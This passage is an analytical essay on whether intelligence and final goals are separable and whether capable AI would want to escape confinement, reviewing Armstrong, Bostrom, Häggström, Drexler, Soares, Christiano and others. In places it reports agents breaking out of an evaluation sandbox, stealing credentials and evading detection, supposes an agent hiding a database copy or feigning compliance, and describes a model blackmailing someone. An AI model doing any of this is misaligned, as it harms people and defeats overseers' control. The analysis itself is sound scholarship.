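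Armstrong first considers theoretical agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that would pursue whatever reward signal we gave it better than any other agent could, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines a similar agent, with impossibly large resources, whose task is to design a smaller one that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeded, the smaller agent would show that high intelligence can be combined with that goal in the real world. Someone who denies this must hold that for some goals the designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years to work on the problem. Armstrong finds this incredible, and its implausibility is a good reason to doubt the denial, but not a proof that it is wrong.

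The second step concerns human-level AI. Armstrong argues that if people could build such systems at all, they could give them a huge variety of goals. Human goals include those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and it seems reasonable that an AI could have any goal a human has had. People also work hard for things they don't care about, as when an office worker fills in forms all day for the wages. Armstrong proposes putting the worker and the employer into one program. The employer part would measure progress towards a goal, for example by counting paperclips, and reward or punish the worker part accordingly. The program as a whole would then pursue anything the employer part could measure.

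A weakness of this proposal is that the worker, like workers in real offices, would have a reason to make the measurements look good whether or not there were more paperclips. Armstrong says the employer would not need to be very intelligent, but a simple employer might be easy to fool. He suggests that a humanlike worker would soon adopt the employer's goal as its own, which would solve the problem if it happened.

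Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, from human-level to superhuman AI, because the process that produces a superhuman AI might be able to give it only certain goals. He argues mainly against *convergence*, the claim that every superintelligence people designed would end up with one of a small set of goals. If convergence were true, designers who wanted a goal outside that set would fail even if they knew about the problem and did everything they could to prevent it.

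Armstrong also appeals to the Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they form a superhuman agent with a goal the engineers chose. They divide the work much as the field planner does, with the Oracle predicting outcomes and the human-level AI supplying the values. A critic who rejects this conclusion would have to explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why connecting one to another system in this way would fail.

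Armstrong claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents people could build, not that they prove it. He also admits that they work less well against the weaker opposing claim that intelligent agents could not have certain large categories of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that even if convergence is refuted, many less extreme relationships between intelligence and goals remain possible. For example, superintelligent machines might tend to have similar goals, as humans do, even if there could be exceptions.

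### Stranger than an alien

Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect with a completely different evolutionary history would desire human women. Bostrom borrows this example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggests on the website Read the Sequences that people instinctively treat sexiness as a property of the woman, like her height, when it depends on who is looking at her. This is an example of what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, the error of projecting properties of our own minds onto the world.

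Bostrom argues that an AI's motives could be even less human than the monster's. The monster evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

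Bostrom thinks we underestimate how much minds could differ, because we are used to comparing humans with one another. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar comparison in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine intelligent birds that consider a nest correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. One of the birds doubts that aliens would care about this, but thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species. It is less hopeful that they would arise in a machine, because building a machine is so unlike evolution.

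These comparisons support the conclusion that an AI's motives *could* be stranger than an alien's. Whether they would be depends on how people made the AI. An AI trained on human writing has a connection to human minds that an alien lacks, though this does not guarantee human motives.

### Three ways to predict an AI's motives

Bostrom describes three ways we might still predict an AI's behaviour. If its designers could give it the goal they intended, we could predict that it would pursue that goal. If engineers made the AI by copying a human brain in detail, it might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Even if we knew almost nothing about its final goal, the instrumental convergence thesis might let us predict some of its instrumental goals. Bostrom thinks this last method works better for more intelligent agents, since they are more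 likely to notice what would be useful to them.

To predict the field planner's goals, we only need to ask who supplied its values. This is harder with language models, because their developers may not succeed in giving them the intended goals. We also can't predict a language model's goals from those of a particular person, because it learns from what many people have written and isn't a copy of any one of them. Bostrom's method of looking for widely useful instrumental goals avoids both difficulties, provided that the system has final goals.

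### Need not be hostile, need not be kind

Sceptics and people who worry about escape can therefore share the premise that intelligence and final goals are separable. Intelligence brings neither a desire to dominate nor concern for humans, so sceptics are right that an AI need not be hostile, and those who worry are right that it need not be kind. Arbital uses the premise to argue both that a nice AI can be built and that, if the builders make a mistake, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice.

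Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence and final goals are separable, using the example of a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would not stop making cubes after realising that they are boring. They argue that another mind could use the same thinking to make cubes for their own sake. Such a mind might get full marks in an ethics exam and still not use its knowledge of ethics to decide what to do.

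The argument assumes that the thinking would work just as well without the human motives that normally accompany it. That is plausible for a mind that already has the necessary skills, but less obvious for one that still has to acquire them, as the Minecraft player does.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the thesis does not establish how easy it would be to give an AI one goal rather than another. Their pessimism also depends on the separate claim that current training methods tend to produce complex, strange, unintended preferences. LeCun's optimism likewise depends on his prediction that engineers will give AI assistants a drive to submit. These two claims conflict in a way that the inferences from separability do not. Deciding between the claims requires evidence about what training does.

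## Arguments that intelligence brings its own values

Some critics deny that intelligence and final goals are separable. If they are right, we could infer something about what a machine wants from its intelligence alone. If intelligence brought concern for others, a confined machine might be safer to keep, but if it brought concern for the machine's own survival, the machine could want to escape even if no engineer had intended this.

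### Moral facts that move whoever knows them

Suppose a very intelligent system runs a dam, and its only goal is to generate as much electricity as possible. It works out that the best schedule would flood a village downstream. Many people feel that a system that intelligent would see that drowning the villagers is wrong, and so wouldn't do it.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström sets out three claims that this argument requires. There must be moral facts that do not depend on anybody's goals or opinions, a view called moral realism. A sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover these facts. Knowing them must also move the agent to act on them, a view called moral internalism. Häggström calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

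The argument protects the villagers only if all of its premises hold. If there are no moral facts, the system may have strong moral feelings, but its intelligence gives us no reason to expect that they favour the villagers. If there are moral facts but the system can't discover them, they can't affect what it does. And if it knows the facts but knowing them doesn't motivate it, it will agree that the flood is wrong and open the gates anyway.

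These views are respectable. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh those judgements. The dam's controller might not be psychologically normal, and its wish for electricity might outweigh its moral judgements.

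Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not rule out a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone. A strong internalist accepts that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but says that this professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, only using the words as other people use them. By the same reasoning, the machine would not have made a sincere moral judgement, but it could still exist.

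A realist could answer that such a machine fails to grasp something and so is not fully intelligent. This may be true in a broad sense of "intelligent", but the machine could still plan the flood competently.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, makes a less ambitious argument about how minds learn. Drawing partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, machines that became highly intelligent would tend to become moral too, with possible exceptions. Dung replies that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation. That doesn't fully answer Railton, whose claim is about responding to moral considerations, not just understanding them. Dung's better evidence is that trainers can already make systems very good at pursuing pointless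 rewards. For example, some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether such training would still work for a system that had to master a wide range of real-world tasks.

Another approach is to derive morality from agency itself. Armstrong notes that the computer scientist András Kornai took up an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent is rationally committed to respecting other agents' freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent needs freedom and well-being to act at all, so it must claim them for itself, and consistency requires it to grant them to others. The last step is doubtful. A burglar needs a ladder, but that doesn't commit him to lending ladders to other burglars. In response to a related argument, the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering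 as possible could be perfectly consistent.

### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why a machine would not reconsider its goals. They criticize the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They believe both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To be out of human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by the word. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

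Müller and Cannon's main example is a program for the board game Go. Existing programs play at a superhuman level and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing except the board. A dangerous one would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame. It seems arbitrary to them that a program could think about bribery and off switches but never about whether some things are more important than winning at Go. This challenges the case for escape in particular, since a program has to look beyond the board to know that it is confined.

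Häggström agrees that the program could have such thoughts but doubts that they would change its goal. The program can judge another goal only by how many games it would win by adopting it, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better. Greater intelligence would not make it accept every moral statement it considered, because intelligence also helps an agent to reject false statements. Müller and Cannon suggest that the program might realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means games won, this statement is false, and a more intelligent program would see that sooner.

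Müller and Cannon point out that people reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. But this adult presumably cared about the child before the game began, and was weighing one existing goal against another. The Go program has no second goal to weigh against winning.

More radical changes of heart are harder to explain in this way. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims in life partly because they don't know clearly what they want, so their flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than superior intelligence. Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal with the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not reason themselves out of. Even hunger strikers, who refuse food for the sake of something else, still get hungry.

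The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making machine could not work out that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its original goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, not simply making paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute. The answer also protects the thesis from any counterexample, since a machine that changes its mind can always be said to have had a different goal all along. We would then have to study real machines to find out whether their goals are this fixed.

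Häggström allows that an intelligent agent could have reason to change its final goal. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip-maker and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The captive gives up its goal because it calculates that doing so will produce more paperclips. In a paper summarised in his blog post *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020), Häggström and his co-authors argue that highly competitive conditions might push advanced AIs towards nearly the same goals. Intelligence would then affect what they wanted, but it would favour goals that were useful for bargaining and making threats, which need not be kind.

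Häggström has the stronger argument on the charge of invalidity. He argues that all the reasoning in these examples serves some goal, so "intelligence" can have the same instrumental meaning in both premises. To restore the charge, Müller and Cannon would need an example of intelligent thought that serves no goal.

A milder, related view is that intelligence brings prudence: an intelligent agent would look far ahead and consider everyone affected, because plans that ignore these things tend to go wrong. The computer scientist Edward Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and rejects it. One of his reasons is the orthogonality thesis, but this begs the question, since anyone who believes that intelligence brings prudence will not accept that thesis. His better evidence is that language models still flatter users and make things up, although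 they have become far more capable. This suggests that greater capability has not been enough to bring prudence so far, but a defender can always say that the models are not yet intelligent enough.

### Goals that come apart

Before defending the theory against Müller and Cannon, Häggström looked for weaknesses in it. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), he considers four: contradictions that arise when goals refer to themselves or to the agent, a challenge from physics, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. He concludes that they call for caution about any prediction of what an AI would want, but are "far from conclusive".

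The objection about self-referential goals weakens the orthogonality thesis the least. Bostrom and Armstrong already make exceptions for goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, and generating electricity, translating tablets and winning at Go are not such goals.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) asks what happens to an AI's goal as the AI comes to understand the world better. Suppose engineers build an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls, so its goal no longer means anything. Tegmark suspects that the same could happen to any goal we express in today's concepts, such as making human life meaningful. Only goals stated in purely physical terms, such as the arrangement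 of particles, are sure to stay well defined, and nobody has found one that would guarantee human survival.

This is a problem for anyone who assumes that a machine's goal would stay fixed as its intelligence grows. But it doesn't show that better understanding leads to any particular new goal. The AI might care about the nearest thing to a soul, such as a conscious mind, or it might stop caring about people, depending on how its builders had made it.

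Tegmark also argues that an AI that understood itself might subvert the goal its makers gave it, as people subvert the goal of their genes by using contraception. But as Boudry observed, people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so contraception does not go against any of their final goals. Tegmark himself says that we are loyal only to our jumble of emotional preferences. An AI in the same position would be loyal to whatever preferences it had actually acquired. The comparison is therefore a reason to fear that engineers will not get what they intended, but it is not evidence that intelligent agents abandon their own final goals.

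Human motivation poses another problem for the theory. People are the only highly intelligent agents we know well, and they do not derive all their other goals from a short list of final ones. Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. If machines were like people in this way, we could not predict their behaviour by working out what would serve a given goal. However, people's messy motives do not show that every intelligent agent must have them. The field planner had very tidy values, although it was not very intelligent.

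### Petersen on learning what one wants

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) thinks that the vagueness of goals could be good news. He points out that nobody could write down a complex goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether to count a staple, a clip twenty nanometres long, or one that would snap the first time anybody used it. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper together, then a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into clips would have failed. Since programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

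There is an old puzzle about how anyone could change their own final goal. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must depend on some further standard, which then looks like the machine's real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Häggström's reply to Lindenfors relies on the first point.

Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well all of one's beliefs and aims fit together, which is too formal to count as a goal. Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, and most readers think he has changed for the better. A machine whose goal both required and prohibited very small paperclips would have to resolve the conflict using everything else it believed and wanted. Petersen argues that one of Bostrom's own proposals, in which an AI keeps revising its guesses about what it ought to value, amounts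 to this kind of reasoning.

The example of the consistent Caligula suggests that coherence alone would not make a machine good. Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity, which starts from Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined such a person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must treat its future selves as partners in its plans.

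A program can be copied, split and modified, so the boundary between its future self and somebody else is unclear. A machine that wanted its successors to carry on its goals would see that it was the successor of earlier systems, and ultimately of its human designers. Petersen thinks it would therefore treat the designers' goals as relevant to working out its own, and might even treat the two as the same. The designers are connected with other people in similar ways, so the machine would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals. Petersen says that looking for this combination is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

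The argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' goals to the machine's. A machine can use its inherited goal to learn what its designers wanted without wanting the same thing. People have learned a great deal about what natural selection favoured in their ancestors, but few treat it as a guide to how they should live. The step is more convincing if engineers build the machine to be uncertain about its goal and to treat that goal as whatever people intend. But then its concern for people comes from that design and not from its intelligence.

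Petersen admits that his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as one that specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly. Although he defends the idea that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, he puts the chance of this at only about 30%.

### Intelligence in the service of life

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses perception to argue that intelligence is laden with values. An animal's senses pick out food, mates and danger and largely ignore the rest, so they do not give it a neutral description of its surroundings.

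This argument is convincing for animals, but how something arose does not by itself limit how people could build it. Eyes evolved in creatures that needed to find food and avoid predators, but a camera works without those needs. To extend the conclusion to machines, one would have to show that intelligent behavior requires values of a particular kind in machines as well as animals.

The paper offers one such argument, based on what AI researchers call the frame problem. Any realistic situation involves too many possibilities to examine. Even in chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, there are 30<sup>60</sup> sequences, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant before it starts to calculate, and values do this for living things. A machine that cared only about maximising one quantity would have no such filter. If it set out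 to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, it would never finish considering possibilities such as rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

An intelligent system does need a sense of relevance. But chess programs beat every human without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves, because they have learned which positions are promising for winning. Their sense of relevance comes from the goal of winning and includes nothing about survival or decency. A defender of the paper could fairly reply that the open world is much less orderly than a chessboard, and that tricks for one kind of problem often fail on others. Even so, a machine doesn't need a list of every conceivable obstacle to deal with one it faces, such as an engineer reaching for the off switch.

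The paper argues that language models get their sense of relevance from human writing, and human values come with it. A model produces text by choosing plausible continuations, and most writers condemn murder. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would not propose using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training text suggests doing so. This plausibly explains why models often behave decently by default, but it is much weaker as an argument that their abilities and values can't be separated. Human writing also contains many believable villains, and the models that Maiya and colleagues trained to adopt malicious personas kept much of their knowledge.

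The paper describes how a helpful model, trying to save a user from being fired, might look for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. It predicts that developers will prevent this with guardrails, which are training that teaches a model to reject unethical actions. But if a model needs guardrails against blackmail, the values it absorbed along with its knowledge were not enough to prevent it.

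### Kindness and the will to live

If the argument from moral facts or Petersen's argument is correct, intelligence would make a machine kinder. If language models absorb human values, that would make them kinder too. Müller and Cannon's argument leads to a kinder machine only if rethinking one's goals tends to improve them, which again raises the question of whether there are moral facts to find.

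A kinder machine might still conclude that it ought to escape, if it could prevent a famine from outside or if its keepers were using it to do harm. A perfectly moral machine might not spare us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if the moral truth is that we should create as much pleasure as possible, such a machine might convert all available matter, including human brains, into something that experiences pleasure more efficiently. Petersen's machine would be easier to contain, since it would take account of its makers' wishes, and they might want it to stay where it is.

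One version of the evolutionary argument, which its author does not accept, implies that an intelligent machine would want to survive. In this version, intelligence is impossible without the values of evolved creatures, and those values developed around survival. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* avoids this conclusion by holding that only self-maintaining systems like organisms have a drive to survive, and that language models merely pick up preferences from text. But most of the people who wrote the text wanted to go on living, and a model might pick up that preference too. By Gewirth's argument, a machine would also claim freedom and well-being for itself, and would have a duty to respect other people's.

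Self-reference, Tegmark's challenge and the messiness of human motives are reasons to think that a machine's goals might be unstable, unclear or hard to predict, but they would not make the machine kind or give it a will to live. If the system at the dam discovered that "as much electricity as possible" had no exact meaning, that would not make it start to care about the villagers or itself.

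## Whether a capable system must want anything

The paperclip-maker, the cuneiform translator and the controller of the dam each have a goal because whoever made up the example gave them one. A real system might be just as capable but have no goal, and then it would have no reason to escape, however intelligent it was.

### Intelligence as a resource

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose hopes for confinement Vinge disputed in 1993, makes the fullest case that a system can be capable without wanting anything. His essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", a powerful AI is a single being that pursues its own goals and resists constraints. In the "resource frame", AI is a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct, and the question is what to build with it.

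Drexler thinks we picture intelligent machines as creatures because we are used to animals, which must do several things that are optional for machines. An animal that never acts will starve, whereas a program can sit idle for a year without harm. A machine also doesn't have to persist as an individual to learn. If a thousand delivery robots send their experience to a shared model, each benefits from what all of them have encountered, and the knowledge remains even if any one robot is destroyed. Drexler, like Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, attributes these differences to what evolution and training select for.

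Many current products are not single models either. Drexler points to compound systems, in which software starts dozens of specialised models for brief jobs and then discards them. He calls the usual behaviour of today's AI *responsive agency*, meaning that it applies intelligence to a task when somebody gives it one.

Drexler would divide large projects among many AI models. Suppose a city wants a bridge. Some models draft rival designs and others look for faults in them. The council picks a design or asks for another round. Other models then order steel and schedule crews, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, while others check the work against the plan. Each model could have any level of intelligence, because only its authority and resources are limited. Only the people need to want a bridge. Drexler says this approach would reduce the risks of AI but not eliminate them.

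He accepts that AI systems can behave as if they had goals of their own, for instance because they imitate people in their training data or because a designer builds in a lasting goal. He calls this *contingent agency*, since it depends on choices engineers could make differently. He also accepts the instrumental convergence thesis, but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A model can write an excellent essay on what a paperclip-maker would do about its off switch without acting that way itself.

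Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mostly on his opponents, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only some designs that don't. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that capability always brings wants. But a person can worry about escape while accepting that many capable systems would be safe. Even if most cities had their bridges designed by well-run committees of models, one company could still build a single agent with a lasting goal because it was cheaper to run.

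The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). A computer follows simple instructions, and although the results can be too complicated for anyone to predict, Fortnow warns against mistaking complexity for desire. He argues that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. Some of his readers asked whether brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, computation can produce creatures that at least appear to have desires. Fortnow might answer that people have something more, such as feelings, but the dispute about escape doesn't depend on whether they do.

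### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry, who draws on Drexler, blames part of the confusion on the word "goal". An evolved creature's goals are drives, such as hunger, that it cannot bargain away, that persist across situations, and that belong to a self with a deep impulse to go on living. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. A route planner's target, for example, changes whenever a user enters a new destination.

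Boudry cites a dispute over a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Séb Krier of Google complained that the forecast assumed AI capabilities must come in a single entity with its own drives. The forecasters answered that people inside AI companies talk about models' motivations all the time because it helps them predict what the models will do. Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, which was whether any one system behaves coherently enough to count as a single agent. Both sides may be right, because attributing motives to a model could help people predict its behaviour well during one task but poorly across many.

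Many goals also fall between Boudry's two definitions, because how long a goal lasts, how many situations it covers and whether its holder has a self can vary independently. A company could give a program a goal with no end date, such as keeping a website online, without giving it any of the fox's drives. The courier's goal is narrow, expires at noon and has nothing to do with love of life, yet it is enough to make the courier go through the window.

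### Steering past obstacles

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2023 that capability and wanting are hard to separate. AI systems at the time were poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and didn't seem to want much. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI became good at long projects without coming to want more.

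An AI wants an outcome in Soares's sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody thinks a blender wants to make apple purée, but if it tipped out the oranges inside it, fetched apples from the larder and plugged itself in, people would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

Soares links capability to wanting because long projects go wrong in ways nobody can list beforehand. Suppose a research project includes 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would need a branch for each of the 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A practical system would instead see what happens and replan toward the same goal. If it changed its goal whenever something went wrong, it would never finish. Soares adds that the goal need not be the one the trainers intended, and that operators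 who try to switch the system off become another obstacle.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. He argued that a system may be very good at working out which actions would produce the most X, and just as good at doing so for Y if someone asks. Such a system has no attachment to either goal, and its operators can change the goal by typing a different request. Language models with access to tools could already find ways round obstacles when asked to. If that counts as wanting, AI systems already had wants, and people controlled them.

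Christiano's main complaint was that the argument switches between two senses of "want". In the first sense, a system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, almost by definition. In the second, a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. This requires a want that the operators can neither detect nor change, and a system could complete a long task without having one. He also asked for an example of a task that AI would be unable to do until it wanted things, since systems were managing longer and longer tasks without obvious signs of wanting. He did think that a system which earned high reward in very varied situations would probably come to want reward, or something that went with it, but he attributed this to training.

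Other participants responded that a system may not need a lasting goal to cope with surprises, because people can ask it what to do next after each one. For example, an AI could work on a six-month project while a human rates each hour's actions by how promising they look. The AI might learn to do whatever the rater will approve of in the next hour, and be indifferent to how the project ends.

Soares's defenders argued best when they separated whether a system has wants from who controls them. A want that operators can choose is much safer than one they can't, but it is still a want, so long tasks could require wants even if Christiano is right about who controls them. The answer also depends on what we count as the system. A model that only answers the question "what next?" may have no aim, like Armstrong's Oracle, but a program that keeps asking it and carries out every answer can steer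 towards an outcome as steadily as any agent. In Drexler's bridge example, the models may want nothing, but the whole arrangement steers towards a bridge, which is a good reason to keep the council in it.

This supports the claim that long tasks need steering, but not the claim about the off switch, which also depends on what a system treats as an obstacle. A program might get around every broken link and missing file yet take no account of the people who can stop it, because its model of the task doesn't include them, just as the Go program considers only the board.

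### Agents that do a day's work

In 2023 nobody could test this dispute on systems that did long tasks well. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do on their own, rates tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 led on this measure in January 2026, succeeding about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer about five hours. That month METR increased its test tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the end of the year, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

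Such agents want things in Soares's sense, at least while they work, so the picture of AI as something that only answers questions is out of date on this point. A coding agent that finds a library missing and half the documentation wrong will usually install the library, work out what the documentation should have said, and keep building the feature it was asked for.

But finishing a task doesn't show that the agent's goal outlasts it, because the measurement stops there. Somebody would have to watch what the agent does next. Suppose an agent has moved a shop's records to a new database, which would take a person a day, and is then told to delete the new database. If the agent deletes it at once, the goal seems to have ended with the first instruction, as Boudry would expect. If it stalls or hides a copy, something has carried over. Even immediate deletion would be imperfect evidence, since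 a system with a lasting goal might comply when refusal would only get it noticed. So agents on long tasks do show the steering that Soares predicted, but their success gives no evidence of the kind of want that Christiano thought the argument needed.

METR measures tasks by the time a human expert needs to do them, and an agent may finish the same job much sooner. One reader of Boudry's essay overlooks this in objecting that agents now pursue goals for about an hour and that this span doubles roughly every seven months. The trend shows that agents can do harder work, which may or may not require them to pursue a goal for longer.

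Another reader cites an incident from July 2026, when agents running OpenAI models got out of a sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents stole credentials and kept setting up short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, which the reader regards as effectively self-preservation. But the agents could have taken the same steps to achieve whatever they were trying to do in the evaluation. If so, their goal was limited to that task, and the incident is weak evidence that AI systems have standing wants. Boudry's distinction may be correct, but a temporary target could have been enough to make the agents leave the sandbox.

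### Caring about survival

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that today's systems lack something more basic than a lasting goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes his view, which belongs to the *enactive approach*. This research programme traces thinking back to how living things maintain themselves. A cell's chemistry makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-creation *autopoiesis*.

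In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in how a cell maintains itself. It must let in matter and energy to make its parts, but close itself off to remain distinct from its surroundings. It has to keep adjusting the balance according to its needs, and this is what makes things in its surroundings good or bad for it.

Di Paolo holds that a machine would need a body in this sense, though not a humanlike one, to care about its survival. Each part would depend on the others, and all of them on the outside world. The whole would also be *precarious*, meaning that it would fall apart if it stopped doing the right things. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it uses them, but may overheat when it does. Such a robot might ask to postpone a job. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because its weights stay the same even when it gives a foolish answer.

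The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, replied there that people sent to fetch coffee don't behave like that. On the enactive view, survival cannot be a subgoal, because a system that cared about existing would care about it more fundamentally than about any job.

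Di Paolo may well be right that nothing could care about its own existence without having a stake in it, but Hinton's argument requires only that a system act to stay in operation, and machines can do that without caring. When something goes wrong on a space probe, it typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. Nobody supposes that the probe minds being destroyed. It does this because its engineers designed it to protect the mission they care about.

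An enactivist could answer that a probe does only what its engineers foresaw, and that coping with the unforeseen requires a system to which things matter. This claim is more interesting because evidence bears on it. Coding agents have no metabolism to maintain, yet they already cope with many obstacles that nobody foresaw. They may fail at some harder kind of work because they lack one, but they have managed a day of software engineering without it, which is a substantial amount of work.

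Boudry makes a similar argument about deception. A moth whose wing patterns fool a bird benefits because its genes spread, whereas a language model has no stake in whether anyone believes its false statement. He therefore calls the model's behaviour the mere appearance of deception, though he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough. The same applies to escape, since engineers who find that a system has copied itself to another machine face the same problem whether or not it cared about escaping.

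A machine that cared what happened to it might be less inclined to leave than one that didn't. Di Paolo used to warn his students that a truly autonomous robot would probably refuse to go to Mars because of the risk. Such a robot might prefer to stay in a locked room with steady power and good cooling.

### The hot mess

A system could also have goals and be bad at sticking to them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving like a "hot mess" that aims at nothing in particular. They put the same task to a model many times and divided its error into two parts:

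Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

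Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent ten times to fix the same bug, and the same automatic test checks each fix. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the correct result is 1. An agent that passes eight times averages 0.8. Its error is the average squared distance from 1, which is (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) / 10 = 0.2. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the other 0.16 is variance. Its error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. The table compares this agent with two worse ones.

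| Repairs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The best of the three agents is the most "incoherent". With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate whenever the agent fails at least once.

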